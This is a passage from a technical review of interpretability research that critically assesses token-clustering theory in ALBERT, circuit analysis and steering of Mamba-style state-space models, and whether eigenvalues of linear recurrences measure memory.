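Both 2023 papers compare the theory with a trained model, ALBERT XLarge v2. This model is unusually favourable to the theory because it uses the same weights at every layer, as the theory assumes. Its trained normalisation factors are also nearly equal, with a mean of 0.44 and a standard deviation of 0.008, so a sphere is a good approximation.

Geshkovski and colleagues gave ALBERT one paragraph from a random Wikipedia article and measured the inner products between all pairs of tokens. The share of pairs with values near 1 grew steadily up to the 24th and last layer, and grew further when they kept applying the same layer, up to 48 times. ALBERT produces its output before its tokens have finished clustering, which fits the idea that the useful state is temporary.

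The result doesn't show that attention caused the clustering. Suppose the tokens are vectors of length 1, and a layer adds the same vector of length $c$ to each. If the tokens are perpendicular to each other and to the added vector, their cosine similarity becomes $c^2/(1+c^2)$. With $c = 3$ that is 0.9, although no token has attracted any other. A bias in a feed-forward layer could do this. Subtracting the average token vector before measuring would remove the effect. Testing more prompts would show whether the one paragraph was typical.

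The other comparison tests an assumption of the theory. Geshkovski and colleagues examined ALBERT's 16 attention heads and showed two, heads 5 and 14, that meet the conditions of the hyperplane theorem, but they say that not all of the heads do. They also estimate that about 14% of random 128 × 128 matrices have the required kind of largest eigenvalue, so about two such heads out of 16 would be expected by chance. The theorem covers only a single head, while ALBERT's 16 heads act together.

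### Tendency or computation?

Clustering also occurs without training, so it can't explain what a particular network has learned. Geshkovski and colleagues found clusters and metastable phases in simulations with random query, key and value matrices, and Rigollet showed how token similarity changes with depth in a transformer with random weights.

The simplest version of the theory gets some learned behaviour wrong. It replaces the learned matrices with the identity, so a token attends most to tokens that resemble it. In the "Aunt Sally" text, the second "Aunt" would attend mostly to the first "Aunt". An induction head has to attend to "Sally" instead, and it needs the learned matrices to do so.

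The theory's creators mostly present it as describing a general tendency. Geshkovski and colleagues call it a toy model that retains "macroscopic characteristics of trained Transformers, namely clustering". Rigollet aims to isolate the structure behind the tokens' collective behaviour. He treats full collapse as a problem for deep networks but several clusters as desirable, because they let the network represent more. *From Low-Dimensional Chaos to High-Dimensional Dynamics in Self-Attention Systems* leaves open whether the motions it finds are useful in trained models.

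The 2023 papers suggest two links to computation, but neither is well supported. The first is that clustered outputs correspond to a small number of likely next tokens. However, a model like GPT predicts the next token from the vector at the last position, so the arrangement of the other tokens around it doesn't directly give the probabilities. The second is that the leaders are the tokens that carry the most information. The theorems identify leaders by their position in space, but whether those tokens are informative depends on training, which the theorems don't cover.

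An intervention could show whether a trained model uses its clusters. A researcher would choose a task with known answers, subtract the average token vector at some layer, and find the groups that remain. The next step is to change the spread within each group and run the rest of the model:

$$x_i' = c_i + s\,(x_i - c_i)$$

Here $c_i$ is the centre of token $i$'s group. Setting $s = 0$ moves every token to its group's centre, which completes the clustering. Setting $s$ above 1 partly reverses the clustering, and the researcher can choose $s$ to match the tokens' spread a few layers earlier.

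If the model computes by sorting tokens into groups, its accuracy should hold at $s = 0$ and fall as $s$ rises above 1. If clustering is a side effect that the model has to compensate for, setting $s = 0$ should destroy information it still needs, while a larger $s$ should reduce accuracy no more than random displacements of the same size. The researcher should also check for the same groups in an untrained network of the same design, since copies of the same word would probably group together there too.

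## Do circuit methods work on recurrent state-space models?

Most circuit research has studied transformers, where each token keeps its own vector and researchers can test attention heads separately. Mamba, a family of language models that Gu and Dao introduced in 2023, originally had neither attention heads nor MLP layers. Its layers still add their outputs to a residual stream, but they pass information between tokens through a fixed-size recurrent state. If circuit methods work on Mamba, they don't depend on the transformer architecture.

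### A gate that implies attention weights

A Mamba layer runs thousands of small recurrences side by side, one for each channel. In each of them, the input $x_t$ is a single number and the state $h_t$ is a short vector:

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, write out how the input controls this rule. From the current token, the layer computes a positive number $\Delta_t$, the gate, which sets both coefficients:

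$$A_t = e^{-\Delta_t a}, \qquad B_t = \Delta_t b_t$$

Here $a$ is a learned vector of positive numbers, one for each coordinate of the state, while $b_t$ and $C_t$ depend on the token. A large $\Delta_t$ erases most of the old state and writes the new input strongly. When $\Delta_t$ is near zero, the token barely changes the state.

Applying the rule repeatedly from an empty state gives the output as a weighted sum of all inputs so far:

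$$y_t = \sum_{s \le t} \alpha_{t,s}\, x_s, \qquad \alpha_{t,s} = \sum_n C_{t,n}\, b_{s,n}\, \Delta_s\, e^{-a_n(\Delta_{s+1} + \dots + \Delta_t)}$$

The number $\alpha_{t,s}$ is an implicit attention weight from token $t$ to token $s$, with $C_t$ as the query and $b_s$ as the key. Unlike softmax weights, these weights can be negative and need not sum to one.

They also depend on every token in between. Suppose the layer writes a value into a coordinate with $a = 1$. After ten more tokens, each with $\Delta = 0.01$, about 90% of the value remains, but one further token with $\Delta = 3$ reduces it to 4.5% of the original. A single Mamba layer could therefore let a new write in the flip-flop task cancel an old one, which a standard attention layer can't do.

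### Patching a state instead of a head

In a transformer, a researcher can patch the value that a head reads from one token and leave the other tokens' values alone. A Mamba state has no separate entry for each token, so replacing $h_s$ replaces everything the channel has kept from tokens 1 to $s$.

Researchers get around this by using two prompts that differ in one word. If the gates are the same in both runs, the other tokens write the same things to the state, so swapping the states changes only that word's contribution. In a deep model the gates differ slightly, because earlier layers have already passed information about the word to later tokens, which changes what those tokens write and erase. Swapping the states carries over these indirect differences too.

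Patching a recurrent layer's state at each position shows how long the layer holds a word, while patching a transformer's values shows which token a head reads the word from. Swapping the recurrent state anywhere between the token where the layer writes the word and the token where it reads the word should have roughly the same effect. When Ensign and Garriga-Alonso patched one layer's state at each position, the effect began one token after the changed name and lasted until the end of the prompt.

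One precise transformer technique did not carry over to Mamba. In a transformer, setting one attention score to minus infinity cuts the connection between two tokens in a head. Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, tried to do the same by subtracting token $s$'s contribution, $\alpha_{t,s} x_s$, from the output, but information about token $s$ could often still reach the output. Before the recurrence, each layer applies a short convolution that mixes every token with the three before it, so the next three inputs also contain information about token $s$. A nonlinearity after the convolution makes it hard to calculate how much. Sharma et al. therefore used a less precise method, which replaces what a token sends to all later tokens with an average.

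### Locating and editing facts

Other transformer methods needed almost no changes. Sharma and colleagues compared Mamba-2.8b with Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of similar size, on facts such as which sport Michael Jordan played. They replaced Jordan with Pelé in the prompt, restored activations from the original prompt one place at a time, and measured how much of the right answer's lost probability each restoration recovered.

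Across 400 facts, restoring Mamba's residual stream worked at the last token of the subject's name in the early and middle layers, and at the last token of the prompt in later layers. Earlier work had found the same pattern in GPT models, but the roles of the components were less similar. In transformers, MLP outputs matter at the last subject token but not at the last prompt token. No component of Mamba follows this pattern, although the output of its recurrence matters mainly at the last prompt token, as attention does in transformers.

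The researchers then used ROME, which changes a fact by making a small (rank-one) edit to one weight matrix. The edit is designed to make the matrix produce a vector that leads to the new answer for a chosen subject, with little effect on other subjects. On 2,000 test facts, edits to any of three matrices scored well across a range of early and middle layers, and edits to the layer's output matrix did best. ROME is therefore useful for editing facts in Mamba, but a successful edit is weak evidence of where a fact is stored, since ROME can insert the same fact in many places.

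A third method replaces the model's path from subject to answer with a linear map estimated from five examples. The map gave the model's answer more than half the time for 10 of 26 kinds of fact, compared with 11 for Pythia.

The blunter method, which blocks a token's information from reaching any later token, suggested at which layers facts move through the model. Blocking the subject's tokens hurt performance most in the earliest layers, where the model has to combine the tokens of a multi-token name, and again around layers 43 to 48, where the recurrence seems to carry the result towards the end of the prompt. Because the method cuts off all later tokens at once, it can't show whether the last token reads the subject directly or through tokens in between.

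### Layer 39 and the missing name

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso studied a harder, three-name version of the indirect-object task in mamba-370m, which has 48 layers and gets about 96% of their prompts right. In one prompt, friends called Isaac, Lucas and Lauren go to an office, and then Lauren and Isaac give away a necklace. The text stops just before the recipient's name, which should be "Lucas".

Layer 39 was a bottleneck. The researchers first prevented every layer from passing task-relevant information between tokens, by feeding each layer's convolution and recurrence with activations from a different prompt. They then restored one layer at a time, always choosing the one that helped most, until accuracy reached about 90%. Layer 39 was always chosen first, and layer 15 was also in every resulting set. Layer 0 was in only 18% of the sets, but removing it completely did serious damage, so it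 seems to process each token in place.

In layer 39, the convolution moves each name one token forward, the recurrence holds it, and the layer writes the relevant information at the last token. To test this, the researchers took the input to the recurrence one token after a name, subtracted the average input for that name, and added the average for another. The model then preferred the intended new answer more than 95% of the time. Names from the first three positions were interchangeable, but names in the second sentence, which repeat earlier ones, had a different representation, so some earlier layer must have marked them as repeated.

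The researchers take this as evidence that the recurrent state stores names linearly. But they edited the input, which also determines $\Delta_t$, $b_t$ and $C_t$, so the experiment doesn't directly show how the state represents a name.

Two automatic circuit-finding methods also worked, and the resulting circuit got 88% of new prompts right. But these methods select connections without showing what they do, and the researchers don't explain what happens before layer 39 or how later layers decode its output. The Mamba account is much less complete than the 2023 account of a circuit in GPT-2 small, which assigned a role to each of the circuit's 26 heads.

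### Induction within one layer

In a transformer, continuing "A B ... A" with "B" takes a previous-token head and an induction head in a later layer. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, looked for the equivalent in a 24-layer Mamba model with 130 million parameters. They replaced one layer's state just before the second A with its state from a sequence containing a different B. The table shows the average change in B's score over 128 random sequences per distance, for the three layers with the clearest effects:

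| Tokens between the two A's | Layer 12 | Layer 17 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +0.63 | −9.65 | −2.02 |
| 16 | −0.54 | −8.09 | −1.81 |
| 32 | +0.79 | −8.73 | −1.48 |
| 64 | −2.18 | −10.16 | −0.99 |
| 128 | −1.94 | −8.44 | −0.66 |

Layer 17 dominates at every distance. At the two longest distances, layer 12 matters more than layer 20, although Wang and colleagues describe layer 20 as a weaker contributor than layer 17 and the other layers as mostly irrelevant.

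Wang and colleagues then traced layer 17's input. Replacing it one token after B lowered B's score by 9 to 17 points, but replacing it at other nearby positions barely changed the score. Both A and B reach that position through the convolution, so the convolution serves as the previous-token head within the same layer. The implicit attention formula suggests how the rest could work. The key written after B would contain A, the value would contain B, and the query at the second A would match that key. They conclude that both architectures use the same algorithm, but they did not test this matching step separately.

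The layer writes the information one token late, as layer 39 of the larger model does. The delay isn't necessary, because the convolution at B already has access to both A and B. Neither group knows why the delay occurs.

### A dictionary of writes

Sparse autoencoders work on Mamba's residual stream without modification. Wang and colleagues trained them on Mamba and on Pythia-160M, and for each Pythia feature they found the Mamba feature with the most similar activity. The correlations averaged 0.74, compared with 0.76 between two Pythia models trained from different random seeds. Individual neurons showed almost no similarity. The closest matches were mostly features for single tokens, so the result shows that the models represent many of the same things but gives less evidence about how they compute.

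A dictionary of residual-stream vectors can't replace what a layer writes to its recurrent state if that state is a matrix. Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, redesigned the method for such states, mainly in Qwen3.5-0.8B. Many of this model's layers use Gated DeltaNet, a recurrence with the rule

$$S_t = g_t\,(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top)\,S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t v_t^\top$$

The state $S_t$ is a matrix, $g_t$ is a forget gate, and each token writes the outer product of a key and a value, $k_t v_t^\top$, to the state. Young's dictionary items have the same form, $\hat k \hat v^\top$, so one item can replace one write.

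In the main test, Young replaced a write with the dictionary item that was most active there and ran the rest of the model. In 92.4% of 4,851 cases, this changed the output less than deleting the write. A random item of the same form usually changed the output more than deletion did. But doing better than deletion is a low standard. The median change in the output with the dictionary item was 37% of the change from deletion at layer 9, and over 70% at layers 1 and 17.

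It's also unclear how much the special form contributes. Young trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder that treats the state as one long vector, then converted each item into the nearest single key–value product. This did about as well as the special form on Qwen3.5-0.8B (91.4% against 91.3%) but worse on Mamba-2-370M (76.3% against 82.9%). In a separate test on the Mamba-2 model, Young's items beat deletion in 88.1% of 2,500 cases. On the larger Qwen3.5-4B, they did no better than chance.

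Young could also steer the model by writing to its state. The goal was to make a chosen token appear within the next 20 tokens. For tokens that the model had initially ranked between 100th and 1,000th, the success rate rose from 33.3% to 100%. Over all four groups, it rose from 8.3% to 25%. Since the first group was a quarter of the 1,200 trials, it accounts for every success, both before and after the edit. The edit therefore never worked for the other three groups.

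### Steering through a bottleneck

Sunku Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, steer Mamba by amplifying parts of its activity. Using a method that splits weights into sparsely used pieces, they found evidence that layer 20 of Mamba-130M is a bottleneck, and traced much of this to a learned bias in the gate $\Delta$. They then multiplied 435 of the layer's 768 "subspaces" by 5 and another 155 by 2. They report an average improvement of 8.27% across seven models and six benchmarks, with settings they chose without using the benchmarks.

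The paper's control experiment doesn't support its explanation very well. On IFEval, an instruction-following benchmark, steering layer 20 gave 72.5%, the same as no steering. Steering neighbouring layers gave 59% to 69%, and steering random subspaces gave 67%. Steering the chosen target therefore did the least harm but didn't improve the score, even though the paper elsewhere reports a 17.5% gain on the same benchmark. Amplifying more than three-quarters of a layer is also a poor test of whether there is a narrow bottleneck.

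As a further test, they trained a modified architecture that did better on several long-context benchmarks. It combines seven changes that they did not test separately, so the improvement doesn't show that removing the bottleneck was responsible.

### Two sets of heads for one sink

Many transformers give the first token far more attention than its content seems to warrant, a pattern called an attention sink. Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, study a similar *state sink* in Mamba, where $\Delta$ is unusually large at boundary tokens such as the start-of-text marker and line breaks. Each channel has its own $\Delta$ in the original Mamba, but Mamba-2 groups channels into heads that share one, so Jiang and Zhang look for the heads responsible for the sink.

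In Mamba-2 2.7B, 254 heads (about 5%) have a $\Delta$ that rises at the start marker but not at other boundary tokens. Switching off their output raised the model's loss on the first eight tokens of a text by 1.84 nats more than switching off the same number of random heads. Switching off the same 254 heads had a similar effect on a second collection of texts.

However, a second set of 254 heads, chosen simply for high activation, had at least as large an effect and shared only 13 heads with the first. The researchers then tested what remained of each set without the shared heads. The numbers are increases in loss, in nats, beyond the effect of random sets of the same size:

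| Model and tokens predicted | First set | Second set | First set without shared heads | Second set without shared heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, start of text | 0.81 | 3.22 | −1.11 | 2.01 |
| 1.3B, line breaks | 1.76 | 8.24 | −1.29 | 3.53 |
| 2.7B, start of text | 1.70 | 2.40 | 0.82 | −0.16 |
| 2.7B, line breaks | 6.79 | 7.34 | 6.58 | 1.68 |

Jiang and Zhang conclude that a single probe finds a circuit but not the only one. The table clearly shows that the first set is incomplete, because in the 1.3B model the second set has a large effect even without any heads from the first. The table gives less support to the idea of two interchangeable circuits, since the last row is the only one where both remainders, which share no heads, do more damage than random heads.

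The heads matter beyond the start of the text. Mamba-2 2.7B passed all 30 trials of a task that requires finding a fact in a 1,024-token passage, but failed all 30 without the first set of heads. Removing other heads with large gate values did not hurt performance. In the original Mamba 2.8B, removing the corresponding channels also made the model fail, but so did removing the control channels, so the failure was not specific to the sink.

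### Does the recurrence explain anything?

Most of these studies use the recurrence to decide where to intervene and then treat it as a box that passes information forward. Young's work is the main exception. Suppose that someone adds a small item $\hat k \hat v^\top$ to a Gated DeltaNet state at token $s$. Later writes are the same with and without the addition, so they cancel when the two runs are compared. What remains is the added item, which the forget gates shrink at every step. If later keys barely overlap with $\hat k$, the score of a candidate token at position $t$ changes by about

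$$(g_{s+1}\, g_{s+2} \cdots g_t)\,(\hat k^\top q_t)\,(\hat v^\top u)$$

where $q_t$ is the query that reads the state and $u$ is the direction in the layer's output that favours the candidate token. The first factor describes how the state changes over time, while the other two describe what the connections read and write. This explanation is both dynamical and circuit-based.

The formula has no fitted parameters, and for eight dictionary items in one head it matched the measured changes with a median $R^2$ of 0.98. It did much worse when Young used it to choose new directions to write. It predicted the direction of the change in 84.6% of 2,000 trials, but the predicted and actual sizes had a correlation of only 0.16. In Mamba-2 and Qwen3.5-4B, the formula was less accurate than always predicting the average change. Young attributes the failure in Mamba-2 to its different gate, but Qwen3.5-4B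 has the same kind of layer as the smaller model, so the gate can't explain both failures.

The state sink suggests a simple dynamical explanation that can also be tested. A large $\Delta$ writes the boundary token strongly into the state, and later tokens depend on what was written. If this is why the heads matter, removing the token-dependent part of $\Delta$ should do nearly as much damage as removing the heads' output. In Mamba-2, this removal raised the loss by at most 0.16 nats, compared with 1.5 to 7.3 nats for removing the output. The heads' importance therefore apparently doesn't come from the $\Delta$ signal used to identify them.

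In the original Mamba, setting $\Delta$ to zero did almost as much damage at the start of a text as removing the output. This setting makes $A_t$ 1 and $B_t$ 0, so the channel never writes anything and loses most of its output. Replacing $\Delta$ with its median, which still lets the channel write, raised the loss by only 0.3 to 0.4 nats on the same tokens.

The circuit diagram doesn't explain why distance affects layers 17 and 20 differently in the induction results. Replacing layer 17's state has about as much effect when the two A's are 128 tokens apart as when they are 8 apart, while the effect of replacing layer 20's state falls by two-thirds. Both layers have the same components, connected in the same way. The difference could come from how quickly each state decays or from how strongly later tokens overwrite it. The product of the $A_t$ between the two A's would show how much of the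 original write survives in each layer, but Wang and colleagues did not report these values.

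## Do eigenvalues show how long a model remembers?

How long a recurrence holds a value depends on what it multiplies that value by at each step. If the matrix $A$ never changes, a mode with eigenvalue $\lambda$ keeps $|\lambda|^k$ of its content after $k$ steps, so its half-life is

$$k_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln |\lambda|}$$

An eigenvalue of 0.9 gives a half-life of 6.6 steps, 0.99 gives 69 and 0.999 gives 693. In the sentiment networks, eigenvalues described the motion only near a fixed point. But a linear recurrence has the same eigenvalues in every state, so a researcher can calculate every half-life from the weights without running the model.

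A complex eigenvalue $\lambda = r e^{i\theta}$ rotates a mode's content by the angle $\theta$ at each step and shrinks it by the factor $r$, so a fixed readout gives $r^k \cos(k\theta)$ after $k$ steps. With $r = 0.99$ and $\theta = 30°$, the readout is zero after three steps, although the mode still has 97% of its original magnitude. After twelve steps, the readout is back at 89% of its original value. A negative eigenvalue rotates the content by 180°, which flips its sign at every step.

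### What a sign flip can compute

The parity neuron changed sign after every 1. A linear recurrence can do the same if the input chooses the eigenvalue:

$$h_t = \lambda(x_t)\,h_{t-1}, \qquad \lambda(0) = 1, \quad \lambda(1) = -1$$

If the state starts at 1, the string 1011 changes it to −1, −1, 1 and then −1, which correctly indicates odd parity. Both eigenvalues have size 1, so the half-life is infinite, but the model uses their signs to compute parity.

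Eigenvalues between 0 and 1 can't do this. During a long run of 1s, the state never alternates, because it either approaches a limit from one side or, at exactly 1, grows by the same amount at each step. Mishra, Tan and colleagues recount in *M²RNN* (2026) that Grazzi and colleagues proved this limitation in 2024 and proposed allowing eigenvalues down to −1.

The remedy is easiest to see in DeltaNet, which is Gated DeltaNet without the forget gate. Its transition matrix is $I - \beta k k^\top$, where the key $k$ has length 1. The eigenvalue is $1-\beta$ along $k$ and 1 in every other direction. Take a state with two slots and $k = (1,-1)/\sqrt2$. With $\beta = 2$, the eigenvalue along $k$ is $-1$ and the matrix swaps the slots. With $\beta = 1$, the largest value the original design allowed, the matrix replaces both slots with their average, which erases the difference between them. *Olmo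 Hybrid* (2026) also uses these swaps to explain why negative eigenvalues are needed.

Even with negative eigenvalues, linear recurrences with a fixed or diagonal matrix can solve only problems in TC⁰, a class that circuits of constant depth can handle. Merrill and colleagues showed this in *The Illusion of State* (2024), and Merrill, Jiang and colleagues restate it in *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (2026). Fixed-depth transformers have the same limit. Parity is in TC⁰, but tracking the order of five objects probably isn't. Part of the difficulty is that diagonal matrices give the same product in any order, whereas changing the order of two swaps can change the result.

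DeltaNet's matrices are not diagonal, so their products can do things that the separate matrices can't. For example, swapping the first two of three objects and then the last two moves all three around a cycle, and repeating this three times restores the original order. Each swap has only the eigenvalues 1 and −1, but the combined matrix has complex eigenvalues that rotate by 120°, so the period of three can't be found from one token's eigenvalues.

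### Right transitions, wrong answers

In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) trained models on logs of Python sessions that shuffle five variables and occasionally print some of them. A DeltaNet with eigenvalues down to −1 tracked the variables on sequences much longer than those it was trained on, in all five runs. A DeltaNet restricted to eigenvalues between 0 and 1 failed, as did a transformer of the same size (280 million parameters).

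They then looked for the eigenvalue of −1 inside the successful network. One head in layer 12 set $\beta$ close to 2 for most commands. They scaled down $\beta$ in one head at a time to prevent negative eigenvalues, and accuracy fell only when they changed that head. This is some of the best evidence that eigenvalues can identify the component responsible for a computation. However, the test doesn't fully isolate the eigenvalue's effect, because $\beta$ also scales what the head writes.

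But the right eigenvalues don't guarantee the right behaviour. *The Automaton Underneath* (2026) studies linear networks whose transitions are reflections, like DeltaNet's swaps. With the usual term that adds the input to the state, the networks learned strings of length 32 but failed on longer ones. Without that term, they were exact up to length 512, even on permutations of five objects. Deleting the term from networks already trained with it restored exact generalisation in 18 of 20, with no retraining. Those 18 had already learned the correct transitions, so their eigenvalues alone would not have shown why they failed.

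*State Propagation Also Satisfies* (2026) likewise finds that some recurrences generalise to longer strings. A complex-valued recurrence trained at length 16 stayed above 96% accuracy up to length 64 on three tracking tasks, as did an ordinary nonlinear recurrent network. But Merrill and colleagues prove, under standard conjectures, that nonlinear networks can solve some problems that no linear recurrence can, whatever its eigenvalues. In their experiments, only the nonlinear networks did well at deciding whether two points in a graph are connected.

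### Same eigenvalues, different memories

Even when $A$ is fixed, half-lives don't determine how strongly an old input affects the output. Suppose that an input enters two modes equally, with eigenvalues 0.99 and 0.9. The output can add the modes or subtract one from the other:

| Steps since the input | $0.99^k + 0.9^k$ | $0.99^k - 0.9^k$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 1.89 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 1.25 | 0.56 |
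| 25 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

The half-lives are 69 and 6.6 steps in both columns, but in the second column the input has no effect when it arrives and has its greatest effect about 25 steps later. The eigenvalues alone therefore don't show whether a model responds immediately or after a delay.

Stacking layers has a similar effect. If two linear layers in series both have the eigenvalue 0.9, an input's effect after $k$ steps is $(k+1)\,0.9^k$. It peaks after eight or nine steps and stays above its initial level for 33 steps, five times the half-life of either layer alone.

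A long half-life can also go with a poor memory. Guan, Kubota and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Determines Learning Direction*, use the *memory function*, the share of an earlier input's variance that the best linear readout can recover from the current state. For unrelated random inputs and a single mode, it is

$$M(\tau) = (1-\lambda^2)\,\lambda^{2\tau}$$

where $\tau$ is the age of the input. A mode with eigenvalue 0.99 recovers only 2% of the newest input, because the state also holds traces of hundreds of others. A mode with eigenvalue 0.9 recovers 19%, and it remains the more accurate of the two for inputs up to 11 steps old. Both totals add up to 1 over all ages. With $N$ modes the total is at most $N$, so a model can reach further back only by remembering each input less accurately.

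In a linear recurrence, the memory function depends only on the eigenvalues, so the full set of eigenvalues determines what a readout *could* recover. The problem in the two-mode example arises because a model has one particular readout.

A mode can also shrink without losing information. In an example from Siems and colleagues, a linear network tracks beliefs about two possibilities that stay equally likely. The network can't renormalise without a nonlinear step, so its state halves every cycle, from (1/2, 1/2) to (1/4, 1/4) to (1/8, 1/8). The belief stays intact until the numbers become too small for the computer to represent.

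### When the input sets the decay

In Mamba, the gate $\Delta_t$ changes the decay at every token, so a channel has no fixed half-life in tokens. A coordinate with $a = 1$ loses half its content once the values of $\Delta_t$ since that content was written add up to 0.69, which can take one token or hundreds.

*Timesteps of Mamba Align with Human Reading Times* (2026) nevertheless uses the eigenvalues of $\exp(A)$ to compare how well Mamba's layers retain information, and finds signs of long retention in layers 16 and 17. In Mamba's usual notation, $\exp(A)$ gives the decay when $\Delta = 1$, so a layer with slow eigenvalues can still forget quickly if its gates are large. The paper also analyses the gates separately and reaches the same conclusion about these two layers, which makes the finding more credible than if it relied on eigenvalues alone.

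The product of the eigenvalues across the tokens of the actual text is a better measure of memory. *Eigenvalues as a Metric for Memory Dynamics in Sequence Models* (Rickenbach, Trisovic and colleagues, 2025) proves that, when the matrix is fixed or diagonal, these products determine how much of each input's contribution survives. The result covers Mamba but not DeltaNet, whose matrices have different eigenvectors at different tokens.

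They also apply the idea to attention by rewriting it as a recurrence with one eigenvalue per step, $\eta_{i-1}/\eta_i$. For softmax attention, $\eta_i$ is the sum that normalises the scores at position $i$. These eigenvalues are hard to interpret as memory. If $\eta$ goes from 1 to 10 and back to 1, the eigenvalues are 0.1 and 10, so the model appears to forget nine-tenths of the past and then recover it. This apparent forgetting comes from the rewriting, because attention at position $t$ divides every token's score by $\eta_t$ alone, and the earlier normalisers cancel.

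In their experiments with six architectures on five tasks, models that did well on tasks with long-range dependencies usually had many eigenvalues near 1. On tasks that required picking out a few items, models had more eigenvalues near zero. This fits the idea that eigenvalues show how long a model remembers, but the experiments compared eigenvalues with overall task scores, which can't test a predicted half-life. In another experiment, on 890 images, hiding pixels with eigenvalues near 1 caused about five times as many errors as hiding pixels with low eigenvalues. This changed the input but not the recurrence, so the eigenvalues may simply have marked the informative pixels.

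### What training leaves in the spectrum

Engineers usually choose a recurrence's initial eigenvalues to give it a long memory. The S4 model does this with a mathematical method called HiPPO, and S4D is a simplified version of S4 that uses a diagonal matrix. The eigenvalues after training may therefore reflect the designer's choice as much as the task.

Starting with slow modes helps a model learn from distant inputs. At an eigenvalue of 0.9, an input shrinks to less than a billionth of its original size after 200 steps, so it has almost no influence on training. At 0.99, 13% remains. Guan and colleagues show that training has no explicit way to extend memory to inputs that the initial state has already lost.

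They tested this on six long-range tasks with S4D, using six random seeds for each setting. With either of the two S4D recipes for the starting eigenvalues, networks with frozen eigenvalues beat networks with trainable ones on four tasks when comparing their best runs and on five when comparing their worst. Freezing usually hurt networks that started from less suitable eigenvalues. On Path-X, the hardest task, it lowered the best score from 82% to 67% for networks whose eigenvalues started evenly spaced along a line. If frozen eigenvalues work this well, the spectrum shows which timescales are available to the network, while the trained output weights determine which ones it uses.

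Rickenbach and colleagues found that eigenvalues moved more during training. S4's eigenvalues started mostly between 0.5 and 1 in size and ended tightly clustered near 1. Those of the LRU, a linear recurrent network, started near 1 and often moved away from it. The researchers conclude that initialisation can't fully explain the trained eigenvalues. Both papers could be right, since they used different models and starting points. A small change near 1 can also have a large effect, because going from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies the half-life by ten.

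The data affect the eigenvalues too. Fokam, Akpevwoghene and Dawson (2026), in *How Temporal Correlations Shape Memory in Linear Recurrent Neural Networks*, solve the learning dynamics of a linear network whose successive inputs resemble each other. In their main example, the target's correlation with the input from $k$ steps ago is $0.6^k$, and two inputs $k$ steps apart have correlation $\rho^k$. A network with one hidden dimension learns these eigenvalues:

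| Correlation $\rho$ between successive inputs | Learned eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.41 |
| 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −0.5 |

The newest input already says something about the previous one, so predictable inputs leave less to remember. Fokam and colleagues prove that, starting from small weights, positive memory develops only if

$$\frac{s_{T-1}}{s_T} > \frac{C_{T-1,T}}{C_{T,T}}$$

Here $s_T$ and $s_{T-1}$ are the target's correlations with the last two inputs, and the right-hand side is the correlation between those inputs. The threshold doesn't depend on the sequence's length or its longer-range correlations. They report that the threshold also held on nineteen real series, including financial data and sunspot counts.

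For $\rho = 0.9$, the ideal network would give the newest input a weight of 2.42 and the earlier ones −0.73, −0.44, −0.26 and so on, which measures how the input has changed. A single mode can only approximate these weights by alternating signs, so the eigenvalue of −0.5 has nothing to do with parity. When Fokam and colleagues gave the network a second hidden dimension and kept the task and data the same, it learned the eigenvalues 0.6 and 0 in all 100 runs, at five values of $\rho$ from 0.7 to 0.9. The mode at 0 passes on the newest input, and the output subtracts the slower mode from it, as in the two-mode example.

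### Cutting the slow channels

In *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*, Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025) tested slow modes by intervening on them. They gave Falcon Mamba 7B lists of facts such as "Mike likes Sara" and asked for one of the facts. They multiplied each channel's decay factors from the second token to the end of the list, and counted the channel as long-term memory if more than 70% of its coordinates kept at least 70% of their content.

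These channels were concentrated in a few layers, especially layer 17. In the three layers with the most of them, setting the channels' decay factors to zero at the first fact sharply reduced recall of that fact. Doing the same to an equal number of random channels had little effect. This is good evidence that the model uses its slow channels, but the experiment doesn't test whether recall fades at the rate the decay factors imply.

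The model recalled the first facts better than those in the middle of the list, and slow decay can't explain this. Mamba's decay factors never exceed 1, so no channel can retain a larger share of the first fact than of a later one. The advantage must come from how the model writes or reads the facts, or from interference between them. In one experiment, starting layer 31 from random positive values instead of an empty state improved recall of the middle facts, which suggests that the first fact benefits from being written to an empty state.

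*Lost in State Space* (2026) gives another reason for caution about inferring memory from eigenvalues. It trained a classifier on the final state of a frozen Mamba to judge whether sentences were grammatical. The classifier scored exactly zero on a correlation measure, although Mamba's eigenvalues start near 1. Using the average of the layer's outputs instead gave 0.253. The paper attributes the zero score to writes to the state that all push it in nearly the same direction. This is plausible, but the scores alone don't establish it.

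*Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* (2026) compares how well recurrences with states of equal size recall 32 stored pairs. Adding decay to a DeltaNet changed its score only from 0.561 to 0.518, a difference that chance could easily explain ($p = 0.86$). This doesn't show that decay is harmless, since a network can learn to keep its decay factors near 1. Removing the short convolution from a Mamba-2 lowered its score from 0.592 to 0.151, so two models with the same kind of recurrence can differ greatly in recall because of a component outside it.

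### A test of the half-life

A convincing test would predict a model's whole forgetting curve and then shift it by changing eigenvalues. A researcher would first measure how well a trained model recalls an item after different amounts of neutral text, and find the slow modes that the recall depends on. They would then change those modes' eigenvalues from 0.99 to 0.98 while keeping the writes and the readout fixed. In Mamba, that means changing $a$ rather than $\Delta$, because $\Delta$ also scales the writes.

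This edit cuts the half-life from 69 steps to 34. If the modes' decay explains the forgetting, recall after 50 steps should now match the old recall after about 100. Raising the eigenvalues to 0.995 should instead double the distance at which recall falls to a given level. Recall at long distances should barely change if the researcher speeds up the decay of modes that already decay quickly but contribute as much to the output as the edited ones. In a selective model, the researcher would make the same predictions from the products along each text, and should also be able to use them to predict which texts cause faster forgetting at the same distance.

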